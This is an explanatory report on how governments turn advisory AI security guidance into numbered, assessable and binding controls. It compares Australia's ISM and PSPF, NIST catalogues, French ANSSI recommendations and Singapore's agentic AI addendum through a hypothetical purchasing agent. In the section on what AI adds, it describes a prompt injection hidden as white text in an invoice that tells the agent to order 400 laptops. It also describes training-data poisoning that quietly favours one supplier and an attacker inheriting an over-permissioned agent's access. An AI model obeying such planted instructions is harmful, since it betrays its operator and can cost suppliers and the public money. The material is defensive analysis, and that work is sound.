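# From advisory AI security guidance to mandatory, assessable controls in national security frameworks

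## How government computer systems are secured and approved

Australia and the United States decide in much the same way whether a government computer system is secure enough to use. An official body publishes a long list of safeguards. The people in charge of a system choose the safeguards that suit it and put them in place, an assessor checks the work, and a senior official decides whether the system may run. Departments must now put AI systems through this process too. But much of what governments have written about securing AI is advisory guidance, which its issuer does not require anyone to follow. Turning it into mandatory safeguards that an outsider can check takes further work.

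A control is a single stated safeguard, such as "Each system has a designated system owner". A control catalogue is an official list of controls, each with its own identifier, that an organisation keeps up to date.

### Who writes the rules

Australia's catalogue is the Information Security Manual (ISM). The Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, writes the manual and revises it about every three months. The ISM is advice. According to *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), the chapter on how to apply the manual, an organisation has no legal duty to comply unless legislation or a direction from a lawful authority compels it.

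Departments must also follow the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), in which the Department of Home Affairs sets out what government entities must do to protect their people, information and resources. The department reviews the framework every year and issued the current version on 1 July 2026 (Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Annual Release*, 2026). *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (Department of Home Affairs, 2026) lists training on AI use among the additions. The framework applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities (Australian Government Architecture, *Protective security policy framework*), which are mostly departments and agencies that are not legally separate from the Commonwealth.

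In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, writes the main catalogue of security controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53. NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI through its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, sets the security rules for its contractors. Those rules matter because company computers hold so much defence information.

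### The six steps

The Directorate drew its approval process from another NIST publication, SP 800-37. The process has six steps: define the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it.

Suppose a department wants an AI agent to handle routine purchasing. The agent reads suppliers' emails in a shared mailbox, looks up each supplier's record, and drafts purchase orders in the finance system for a purchasing officer to approve. This is a small example of agentic AI, which refers to AI systems that plan and take actions through tools, with limited human direction.

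Three people matter most to the system's approval. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security roles* (2026), the system owner, perhaps the head of procurement, takes the system through all six steps. The owner may hand its daily running to a manager but remains responsible for it. The assessor tests the controls, and the authorising officer decides whether the system may operate. The authorising officer is the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate for systems up to SECRET, and the Director-General of the Australian Signals Directorate or a delegate for TOP SECRET systems.

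In the *define* step, the owner, in consultation with the authorising officer, sets the system's boundary, its importance to the organisation's work, and its security and resilience objectives. They base these on how much harm a compromise of the system would cause. The boundary is hard to set for the purchasing agent because the mailbox and the finance system belong to the department, but the language model may run on a company's servers. If the owner leaves the model outside the boundary, the later steps are easier but less useful.

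In the *Select* step, the system owner starts from the ISM controls marked for the system's classification level and tailors them. Every control has an applicability marking that shows which levels it covers (non-classified, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET or TOP SECRET). The Australian Signals Directorate describes its controls as a baseline and warns against treating them as exhaustive, so the owner also has to analyse the particular system's risks and add whatever the catalogue lacks. The authorising officer approves the selection before anyone builds anything. This step allows a good deal of discretion, and two departments with near-identical agents could end up with different lists.

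In the *Implement* step, the owner puts the controls in place and records any departure from the plan. For example, if the plan was to give the agent access to one mailbox, but the email software can only grant access to all of them, the owner should record this in the annex to the system's security plan.

*Assess.* The assessor checks whether the controls are correctly in place and work as intended. The owner, assessor and authorising officer first agree on the scope of the testing. The department may use its own staff or hire an assessor from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), the government's register of people qualified to test systems against the ISM. For TOP SECRET systems, the Directorate supplies the assessors. The assessor then reports on the system's strengths and weaknesses, the risks of running it, how well the controls work and what needs fixing, but does not approve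 or reject the system.

In the authorise step, the authorising officer receives the assessor's report, the security plan, a dated list of outstanding fixes, and plans for incidents, changes and monitoring. Based on these documents, the officer can grant an authorisation to operate, grant one with limits such as an expiry date or reduced functions, or refuse. A limited authorisation for the purchasing agent might allow it to draft orders below a certain value for six months.

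*Monitor.* The owner watches the system for as long as it runs and reports on its security to the authorising officer at least once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate gives examples of events that should prompt another look: a new threat, a major incident, a control that is weaker than planned, and a major change of architecture. Any new or modified control calls for another assessment, after which the officer may tighten the limits or revoke the authorisation. The directorate's examples do not include a vendor replacing a model with a newer version. That can change an agent's behaviour while every server and connection stays the same, so someone has to judge whether it should prompt another look.

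### What it means to accept residual risk

No set of controls removes every risk. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and an authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal acceptance of it. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security principles* (2026), residual risks, including inherited and shared ones, are accepted before a system is used, and the organisation must keep managing them afterwards. An Australian National Audit Office audit of the Department of Defence quoted an earlier Protective Security Policy Framework rule that entities could process information only on systems whose residual risks the responsible authority had accepted.

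Accepting a risk does not reduce it, but it means that a particular person has examined it and is accountable for it. The American wording is plainer about who bears the consequences. Under an older text of control CA-6 from SP 800-53, available as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CA-6 Security Authorization*, officials explicitly accept risk to the organisation, individuals, other organisations and the nation. These officials must be federal employees, so a contractor cannot accept the risk for them. Similarly, in Australia, the decision for commercial services belongs to the security chief of the organisation that uses the service.

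The security chief might accept that some of the purchasing agent's drafts will contain the wrong quantity, since an officer reads each one before it goes out. The chief could reasonably refuse an agent that can change a supplier's bank details.

### What AI adds to ordinary computer security

AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so a stolen password or an unpatched server endangers the purchasing agent just as it would a payroll system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, therefore recommends that organisations handle AI security within their existing frameworks. But AI also brings weaknesses that older controls cover poorly or not at all.

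**Prompt injection** is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it act against its operator's instructions. It works because a language model receives those instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In the example, an attacker can exploit this through the mailbox without a password, using only the department's address for invoices. The attacker poses as a supplier and sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to order 400 laptops from a new vendor. The purchasing officer who opens the invoice can't see the line, but the agent reads it.

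In a related, long-standing attack on databases, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or a number. Programmers have a good remedy, which is to fix the command in advance and pass the user's text separately, as data. Prompt injection has no equally firm remedy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) advises checking and cleaning incoming content and clearly separating it from instructions, but warns that none of this can be relied on to eliminate the attack. The agent's designers should therefore treat an email as untrusted throughout and ensure that nothing in it can change the agent's permissions or skip the human approval.

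**Poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with a model or its training data so that the model later behaves badly. The department might download a free model for its purchasing agent that someone has altered, or it might train the agent further on past orders that include records a dishonest employee planted to favour one firm. The agent could then work normally for months while giving one supplier slightly too much business, which few tests would catch.

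The ISM controls against poisoning are to verify the source and integrity of models and training data, and to validate the data. They protect better against tampering in transit than against tampering at the source, because a matching digital fingerprint proves only that the department has the file its publisher released, not how the publisher trained the model. In the September 2026 edition, the explanatory paragraph above these controls describes a different problem, the leaking of sensitive data through a model's output, so readers have to work out the controls' purpose from the controls themselves.

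**Theft of model weights** means copying the numbers a model learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model elsewhere, without its owner's restrictions, and study it for ways to attack the original. The risk to the department depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model has the most to lose from theft, but if the department keeps its own copy, trained on its purchasing records, a thief might also extract confidential prices from it. An attacker who cannot reach the file can try to imitate the model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. The Australian Signals Directorate addresses imitation directly, through limits on query rates and computing resources. General measures such as encryption and access control are the main protection for the file itself.

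**Excessive permissions** are the weakness the department can control most. The purchasing agent only needs to read one mailbox and the supplier records, and to write drafts. A busy technician may copy an existing purchasing officer's permissions to save time, which also lets the agent approve orders and edit bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

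Permissions also determine how much harm the other weaknesses can do. The hidden line about 400 laptops leads to a bad draft if the agent can only draft, but to an order if it can approve. The same is true if the model misreads an invoice with no attacker involved. Human approval is a safeguard, but a weaker one if the officer has 200 drafts to review in a morning.

### From a sentence of advice to a working system

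CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance, which it co-wrote, on 1 May 2026. The guidance advises organisations to adopt agentic AI while "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", and to use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Few security specialists would dispute the limit on access, but the limit on tasks is harder to apply to the purchasing agent. Drafting an order looks low-risk because a draft commits nobody to anything, but the agent works with bank details and confidential prices. The head of procurement and a colleague could therefore read the same guidance and disagree about whether it advises against the whole project.

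The advice has not yet reached the technician who sets up the AI agent's account and needs to know which permissions to withhold. The assessor needs a requirement definite enough to test, and the security chief needs to know whether failure to meet it is a reason to refuse authorisation. What has to happen before the advice changes how the agent is built?

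## Advice, numbered controls and binding requirements

If the advice against broad or unrestricted access were numbered and otherwise left unchanged, the technician still would not know which permissions to withhold, the assessor could not test the result, and no one would have to follow the advice.

It is easy to run together five properties that a statement about security can have:

- It is *identifiable* if it has a label of its own, such as a number, that picks it out from everything else in the same document.
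- It is *specific* if it names an action and the person or organisation that should take it.
- It is *assessable* if an independent assessor can decide from evidence whether an organisation meets it.
- It is *binding* if law, government policy, an official direction or a contract requires a named party to follow it.
- It is *enforced* if failure has a consequence, such as a refused authorisation or a cancelled contract.

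A statement can have any one of these properties without having the next one on the list.

### Why no property guarantees the next

A recommendation can be numbered without being specific. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), a guide from the French national cyber security agency, contains recommendations numbered R1 to R35. R1 is to apply security measures in each phase of an AI system's life: training, deployment and production. The number makes R1 easy to cite, but R1 does not specify most of those measures or who should take them, so a technician cannot tell from it what to do.

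A statement may specify who should act and what they should do but still be impossible to assess. Under ISM-1395, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for procurement and outsourcing* (2026), service providers and their subcontractors give "an appropriate level of protection" to any data entrusted to them. One assessor might accept encryption while another wants the data on separate servers, and the wording doesn't establish which of them is right.

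Recommendation R6 in the French guide is much easier to assess. ANSSI recommends storing models in secure formats such as safetensors and forbidding insecure ones such as pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Searching a company's servers for pickle files would largely show whether it follows R6. But R6 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. R6 is also not fully specific, even though it is assessable, because it doesn't name anyone who should act.

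Binding terms can go unenforced, and the ISM addresses this with separate controls. ISM-0072 covers putting security requirements into contracts with service providers. Three others cover the customer's right to verify compliance (ISM-1571), the regular use of that right (ISM-1738) and break clauses for a provider that fails to meet the requirements (ISM-1804). These are needed because a signed contract doesn't ensure compliance, and a department can have the right to check without ever using it.

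### One ISM entry, field by field

ISM-1452 covers risks from suppliers. It matters for the purchasing agent because its language model, email software and hosting may come from three different companies. The entry has five short fields and one sentence.

**The identifier** is ISM-1452. The number doesn't describe the control's subject, but it lets a contract, a security plan and an assessor's report refer to the same safeguard. It also stays the same when the wording changes. An unofficial history, ismcontrol.pages.dev's *ISM-1452*, traces this control under the same number back to 2015. A control can also keep its number when it is removed and later reinstated. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2025 changes* (2025), the agency brought back an earlier control on identifying security risks, rewrote it and kept its old number, ISM-1203.

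**The revision** is 7, so someone who wrote a security plan against revision 6 can see that the text has changed, but not by how much. The Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2024 Changes* (2024) records that the agency replaced "ICT equipment" in ISM-1452 with IT equipment and OT equipment that month. Operational technology (OT) runs physical processes such as pumps and power supplies, so the edit explicitly named a whole class of suppliers. By contrast, ISM-1971 reached revision 1 in September 2026 because "security assessment" became "security control assessment". To tell the two kinds of change apart, a reader has to check the change notes the agency publishes with each release, which list every amendment by control number.

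**The date**, June 2026, is when the control last changed. If an assessor tested the department's email service in March 2026, the report cannot have covered the current wording of ISM-1452, and someone should check whether the difference matters.

The applicability marking is "NC, OS, P, S, TS", which covers every level from non-classified to TOP SECRET. The marking helps system owners select controls and lets the agency treat the levels differently. For example, ISM-1793 provides for an IRAP assessment of managed service providers at least every 24 months at every level except TOP SECRET. Under ISM-1971, the agency's own assessors assess TOP SECRET services.

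In the Information Security Manual (ISM), "applicable" can't mean "compulsory", because the Australian Signals Directorate explains that the non-classified marking covers non-government systems as well as government ones. For example, ISM-1452, which deals with assessing suppliers, is "applicable" to a bakery's laptop even though the bakery has no duty to assess its suppliers.

**The Essential Eight flag** for ISM-1452, the control on supplier risk assessment, is "N/A". The Essential Eight is the agency's short list of basic protections, including prompt patching and multi-factor authentication. The flag lets an organisation working through that list pick out the relevant controls from the much longer catalogue. Supplier risk assessment is not on the list. The flag does not indicate how important a control is, but a department that reported only on its Essential Eight controls would omit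 ISM-1452.

The control text comes last and states that "a supply chain risk assessment is performed" for suppliers of operating systems, applications, equipment and services, to judge their effect on a system's security risk. It doesn't specify who performs the assessment. For the purchasing agent, the head of procurement and the security team might each expect the other to do it, so the department has to settle this in its own plan. Other controls do name someone. For example, the rewritten ISM-1203 makes system owners responsible for conducting a threat and risk assessment in consultation with the authorising officer.

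An assessor can easily test part of ISM-1452 by asking for the list of suppliers and the risk assessment for each. Judging whether the assessments are any good is harder. The control sets no minimum content, so a two-page questionnaire that the model's vendor filled in about itself might count.

The older wording was firmer on some of these points. The 2015 version began "Agencies should perform a due diligence review of suppliers", mentioned the supplier's country of origin, and placed the review before the purchase. By June 2020 the wording no longer included "Agencies should", and in September 2022 the country of origin and the timing dropped out too. A department that signed with a model vendor in January and assessed it in July would have departed from the 2015 text, but could argue that it complies with the current one. The explanatory paragraph above the control places this work during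 procurement, although that paragraph is not part of the control.

### Controls that are still recommendations

The entry for ISM-1452 no longer has a field for how strongly anyone expects it to be followed. The unofficial history still shows a priority of "should" for the control, and iTnews' *Govt pushes Flash, Java, web ad blocks in revised infosec manual* describes three browser controls in the 2018 release with a "must" priority. The manual's publishers later moved away from these priorities. Computerworld quoted their aim of replacing a "compliance-based" manual with a principles-based framework that organisations apply through their own risk management. Risk Academy's *Information Security Manual update* counts 687 entries from which one release removed "should" and "must".

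The controls are written in the present tense. "A supply chain risk assessment is performed" reads like a description of something already happening, and a newcomer could take it for a firm rule. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) describes nearly every new or amended control as "recommending" something, including ISM-2113, on human approval of sensitive actions by AI applications. The June 2025 notes even describe the old text of ISM-1203 as a control "recommending that agencies must" identify risks, which makes little sense unless the reader separates a control's wording from its force.

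An ISM control is a recommendation from its issuer, but it can still be binding on a particular reader. Government policy may require a department to apply ISM-1452, and a contract may require the same of a software company, while a bakery remains free to ignore it. Whether a control is binding depends on the party, so no single word in the catalogue could be right for all three. This is a good argument for taking "must" out. But without it, a system owner who can't do everything at once has lost a signal about which omissions the agency considers most serious.

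New Zealand's manual still marks how binding each control is. *NZISM 3.8 to 3.9*, an unofficial comparison of two editions, shows a compliance column with entries such as "Should" and "Must Not", the latter for a ban on using shared credentials for privileged access. Other governments give a whole document one status. The Queensland Government's *Supply chain cyber security risk management framework* (2026), which covers much the same subject as ISM-1452, has the words "Non-mandated" in its header. Readers see the status before they reach the first recommendation, but it applies to everything in the document.

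### Two French rules called R9

The wording and numbering of a recommendation can mislead readers about whether it is binding. In the English translation of ANSSI's French guide, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024), Recommendation R9 is that an AI system "must be configured so that it cannot automatically execute critical" actions, such as bank transactions. But the opening page of the French original states that the recommendations are not normative unless a regulation provides otherwise. The translation omits this sentence. It does warn that the French version prevails in any conflict, but an English reader who sees "must" in R9 has little reason to check the original.

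The page after recommendation R9 includes a warning about hosting that French public administrations must apply "Rule R9". This is a separate, binding rule from a government circular on the state's use of cloud computing. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the rule requires administrations that outsource the hosting of particularly sensitive data to use cloud services with the SecNumCloud security qualification, which ANSSI awards. According to a later reply, also from the Assemblée nationale, a law of May 2024 contains the circular's principles in a stronger form.

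An identifier is therefore ambiguous without the name of its document. If a contract required a supplier to "comply with R9" without naming the document, that could mean a ban on automatic payments or a requirement for a particular kind of data centre.

The guide's own recommendation on cloud hosting, R14, is to prefer SecNumCloud services in certain cases, including when the data are sensitive. A ministry with particularly sensitive data can thus face nearly the same measure both as advice in R14 and as a duty under the circular, while a private company faces it only as advice. The two rules differ mainly in who issued them, with what authority and to whom.

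The guide's recommendations also vary widely in how testable they are. R35 recommends reviewing an AI tool's access rights when the organisation switches it on and regularly afterwards, for example every month. An assessor can ask for the dates of these reviews. R17 recommends ensuring that the system is not vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. An assessor can establish that certain tests found no such weaknesses, but not that the system has none. R27, which bears most directly on the purchasing agent, recommends limiting "or even" prohibiting automatic actions when the AI system works from uncontrolled inputs such as emails. A department that imposed one trivial limit could claim to have followed it.

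Numbering has still been useful. The *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), from Campus Cyber, a French centre that brings together companies and public bodies working on cyber security, goes through recommendations R1 to R35 in order and attaches practical measures to each. The measures for R6 include a list of approved formats and a scan of models for any others. The measures for R9 begin with an inventory of critical actions, because an organisation must identify these actions before it can keep AI away from them.

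Because the recommendations are numbered, the contributors could also say exactly which ones gave them trouble. R12 recommends keeping training, deployment and production in separate environments, ideally on separate machines. All of the contributors reported difficulty getting access to graphics processors, the costly chips that AI models run on, and Campus Cyber describes separate systems for each phase as impossible within a corporate group at current costs. The guide suggests substitutes, such as reserving computing time in the cloud. R12 is voluntary, so the companies could admit this difficulty openly. If it had been binding, they would have needed exemptions, and some might have been less frank.

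### Singapore's voluntary controls

The controls in Singapore's AI security guidance are voluntary. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide of measures and controls that system owners "may consider". CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) introduces an addendum to both documents. The agency released the addendum in June 2026 after a consultation that ran from October to December 2025. It explains how to map an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could get in, offers controls for each stage of development, and works through examples such as coding assistants and fraud detection.

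During the consultation, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) opened its feedback by welcoming the draft's "explicit confirmation" that the addendum was an informational supplement and not a mandatory document. The chamber represents nearly 650 companies, which had an interest in this point because a company can fail any practical control in a mandatory document.

But the disclaimer covers only what the agency itself requires. A Singaporean bank could write the addendum, unchanged, into its contract with the vendor of an onboarding agent, and the vendor would then have to follow a document that its issuer calls voluntary.

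### Changing the numbers or changing the force

Numbering a statement identifies it but does not make it binding. If the joint guidance on agentic AI numbered every sentence and changed nothing else, its sentence against broad or unrestricted access might become AG-112, but it would still be advice.

The department can now list AG-112 in its security plan and record how the purchasing agent's permissions address it. Another agency can write detailed measures for it, as Campus Cyber did for the French recommendations. When the publishers revise the guidance, readers can track AG-112 across editions, provided the existing numbers stay the same when new sentences are added.

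Numbering the sentences does not help the technician, because "broad" is as vague as before. It also adds confusion by giving numbers to the many sentences in any guide that explain a threat or give an example and contain nothing to carry out. A department could report that it meets 80% of the numbered sentences, but the figure would mean nothing. This is why a catalogue such as the ISM numbers only its controls, not the explanation around them.

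If the guidance stays unnumbered but the department's contract obliges the company supplying the purchasing agent to follow it, the company has a duty from the day it signs. Its lawyers will read the guidance, perhaps for the first time, and its engineers will have to answer their questions. That alone may change how the company builds the agent, which numbering the guidance could not guarantee.

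The two sides may disagree about what the guidance requires. The company might design the agent to read every supplier's file and argue that this is not broad access, since any supplier might send an invoice, while the department thinks the agent should open only the file of the supplier in question. The contract makes the guidance binding but no clearer, so they have to negotiate or go to court. The contract also binds only the company. If the department's own technician sets the permissions, the person whose work matters most has no new duty. If the publishers revise the guidance, the two sides also need to know which edition applies. ISM-1793 avoids that problem for IRAP assessments by specifying the latest release available before the assessment begins, or a later one.

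A contract that cited ISM-1452, revision 7, would combine a stable reference with a duty, but it would still allow the two-page questionnaire. To rule that out, the department would have to add what the control omits: who does the assessment, what it covers and that it must be complete before signing, which the 2015 wording already required.

The table lists the cases. "Depends" in the last two columns means that a policy, direction or contract outside the text determines the answer.

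| Case | Identifiable | Specific | Assessable | Binding | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISM-1452, supplier risk assessment | Yes | Action only | Whether it exists, but hardly its quality | Depends | Depends |
| ISM-1395, "appropriate" protection | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| French R6, secure model formats | Yes | Action only | Largely | Not by itself | No |
| French R17, side-channel attacks | Yes | Aim only | No | Not by itself | No |
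| French cloud circular, rule R9 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, on state administrations | Depends |
| Singapore's agentic AI addendum | As a document | Addressed to system owners | Varies by control | No, unless a contract adopts it | No, unless a contract adopts it |
| Guide with every sentence numbered | Yes | As before | As before | No | No |
| Unnumbered guide required by contract | As a document | As before | As before | Yes, on the supplier | Only if the customer checks and acts |

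## Why advice on AI security may not change practice

The head of procurement could read the joint guidance on agentic AI, agree with all of it, and still put the purchasing agent into service with far too much access. There are five reasons this might happen:

1. The guidance doesn't name anyone in the department who has to carry it out.
2. Narrowing the agent's permissions costs money this month. The attack it would prevent may never come, and some of the harm would fall on suppliers.
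3. The department spends first on whatever its auditors check, and they don't check this.
4. "Broad" access is so vague that the department can claim to comply whatever it does.
5. The agent's supplier never agreed to follow the guidance, so the department can't insist on it.

On this argument, incentives can keep people from following the advice even when they are careful and agree with it, so publicity and training would not be enough to change practice. But the evidence for the five premises is uneven, and much of it comes from British businesses, whose position differs from a government department's.

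### Advice without an owner

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, call the lack of an owner a "governance vacuum". In the public bodies they describe, the IT, security, legal and procurement teams each have a formal remit, but none covers how ordinary employees use AI tools, and no unit has to answer for an incident. The remits predate everyday use of AI, so the gap can exist without anyone having been negligent.

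Advice can, however, name an owner, and recent Australian advice does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) lists a new principle, GOV-08, which makes the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. In September the Directorate added ISM-2135, which covers what a register of AI agents should contain, including each agent's owner and business purpose. The purchasing agent's entry would presumably name the head of procurement as its owner.

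However, someone also has to act on a recommendation to name an owner. If nobody in a department is responsible for AI, nobody has the job of starting the register. The Australian government partly addressed this problem with a policy that requires agencies to appoint an official accountable for AI. According to Information Age's *Government agencies to outline AI use*, the policy exempts Defence and the "national security community", so it leaves out the agencies with some of the most sensitive systems.

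### Staff use of unapproved AI

The lack of an owner matters most when staff use AI outside any official system. An official who pastes a draft contract into a chatbot through a personal account sends it to a company that may have no agreement with the department, and security staff may never know. Salahuddin and colleagues call this shadow AI. It is one of ten causes of failure they identified in their July 2026 study of how AI undermines security governance in public bodies.

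The causes come from published research and official documents, and were selected for being specific to AI, relevant to the public sector and traceable to a particular institutional mechanism. They fall into seven domains: general structural conditions, accountability, procurement, security capacity, staff behaviour, data sovereignty and the opacity of AI systems.

The researchers then rated five frameworks against each cause. Two come from NIST, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The others are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; and COBIT, a framework for governing IT. "Full" means that a framework has explicit controls or accountability structures for the cause, "Partial" means that it has general guidance which an organisation would need to adapt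 substantially, and "None" means that it has no relevant provision.

| Cause of failure | What it means | NIST CSF | ISO 27001 | COBIT | NIST AI RMF | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed asymmetry | Staff adopt AI faster than institutions can write rules | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| Governance vacuum | No unit is accountable for staff use of AI | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
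| No AI procurement policy | Buyers don't ask about training data or robustness | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Capacity overload | Security teams are too small for the new threats | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Alert fatigue | False alarms hide real attacks | None | None | None | None | None |
| Supply chain exposure | A breach at one vendor affects all its clients | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
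| Shadow AI | Staff use tools nobody has approved | None | None | None | None | None |
| Data sovereignty | Data goes to platforms in other countries | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Opaque decisions | Nobody can trace how the AI reached a result | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| Staff AI literacy | Staff don't understand the tools' limits | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

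Salahuddin and colleagues rated all five frameworks "None" for shadow AI. They found no controls for detecting unapproved tools, no registers of approved uses and no governance requirements for shadow AI. COBIT, for example, assumes that IT decisions pass through formal channels, but employees can bypass these by using AI tools in a browser.

The study is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measurement. The researchers acknowledge that they did no interviews or case studies, and the ratings are their own judgements. Their evidence that shadow AI is common is a 2025 survey by UpGuard, a security vendor with an interest in the problem. The survey covered workers in general and found that over 80% used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential data with AI platforms.

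The text and the table are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, none of the five frameworks addresses the governance vacuum, but all five are rated "Partial" in the table. The AI RMF gets "Full" for opaque decisions because of an "Explain" function, which is not among the four functions the researchers list for it.

A larger omission for Australian readers is the ISM, which the Canberra-based researchers neither rated nor cited. Their only Australian Signals Directorate reference is a 2024 guideline on AI in government systems, which they describe as covering secure deployment but not adoption by employees. By July 2026 the ISM did address employees' use of AI. Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) introduced ISM-2074, under which an organisation develops, implements and maintains a policy on the use of general-purpose AI.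 The explanatory text in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for personnel security* (2025) advises warning staff against posting work information to AI tools without authorisation. Under ISM-2095, from March 2026, staff who use their own devices to access OFFICIAL: Sensitive or PROTECTED systems or data may not give unapproved AI agents access.

On the study's scale, the ISM would probably be rated "Partial" for shadow AI. ISM-2074 doesn't specify what the policy must contain, and ISM-2095 covers only agents and only privately owned devices, so it would not stop someone from pasting a contract into a chatbot on an office computer. Neither control involves looking for unapproved use.

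Australian departments also have rules outside the ISM. A Protective Security Policy Framework *Policy Advisory* limits which generative AI products entities may make available for work with OFFICIAL information. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that at the Department of Finance, the sensitivity of the data determines which tool staff may use, and that public chatbots are only for unofficial and non-sensitive official information. The study therefore understates what Australian officials have been told to do, though these documents contain no evidence of how many comply.

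### Costs now, uncertain benefits later

The best figures on what cyber breaches cost organisations come from Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year estimated the cost of the most disruptive one. The median was £0, and three quarters of businesses put the cost at £200 or less. Even the 95th percentile was only £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

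A manager who knew these figures might reasonably hesitate to spend much on security. In an interview for the same survey, someone at a small health and social care business said the company was under too much economic strain to find "18 grand" for new computers.

But most of these attacks were phishing (deceptive messages), and few can have involved a company's own AI system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) warns that very expensive incidents are rare and hard to capture in a survey of this size. If a few disasters cause most of the losses, the median is a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing them.

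Some of the losses also fall on people who had no say in how much was spent on security. If the purchasing agent leaks suppliers' confidential prices, the suppliers bear much of the damage. If someone steals a powerful model and removes its restrictions, the people harmed by its misuse may never have dealt with the company that failed to protect it. An organisation that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little, even if it estimates them correctly.

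The best objection is that organisations already do a good deal without compulsion. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) survey, 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 73% restricted administrative rights. About 24% had controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme for basic protections, although only 17% had heard of it. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) also found that sellers of AI security services mostly attributed client interest to a wish for protection against breaches, disruption and supply chain attacks.

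Still, businesses tend to voluntarily adopt measures that are easy or familiar. Malware protection often comes with the computer, while only 47% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Working out exactly which records a purchasing agent needs is more like these less common measures, because it takes someone's time and must be repeated when the agent changes.

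### Spending on what someone checks

The evidence that budgets go first to what auditors check is mostly indirect. In the British survey, an interviewee at a small information and communication business said Cyber Essentials needed investigating "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity that had never found the scheme very useful was considering Cyber Essentials Plus, a stricter version with an external technical test, because insurers increasingly wanted it.

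The figures for large businesses are consistent with this. Between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 surveys, the share that required suppliers to have Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%, and the share that held it themselves rose from 21% to 35%. Demands from customers may have caused some of the rise in certification, but the survey can't establish that, and the latest sample included only 155 large businesses.

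In the survey of AI security sellers, over half named regulatory requirements as a reason for clients' interest, and just under half named contracts. More sellers named the wish for protection than either of these. However, the sellers were describing their clients' motives, and clients may prefer to say they want to be safe even when their aim is to pass an audit.

The premise fails for most businesses for the simpler reason that nobody audits them. Only 18% had carried out a cyber security vulnerability audit in the previous year. The premise fits a government department better, since its systems are assessed and its security chief has to sign for the remaining risk. However, the British survey leaves out public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities.

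Cyber Essentials is also voluntary for most of the businesses that hold it. Customers and insurers can get businesses to spend money on a safeguard without any law, if they can tell which businesses have it. So this premise is a stronger argument for making advice assessable than for making it compulsory.

### Vague promises and the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. These went further than advice because each company publicly promised to act, but the companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance.

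Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The text of the commitments included no test for whether a company had done enough, so they first had to decide what the promises meant. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

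Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement, even after the team had broken it into smaller pieces and was developing criteria for each.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. They scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, which had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. The average for this commitment was 17%, based on the company scores. Wang and colleagues give that figure in their summary but report 22.9% in their results.

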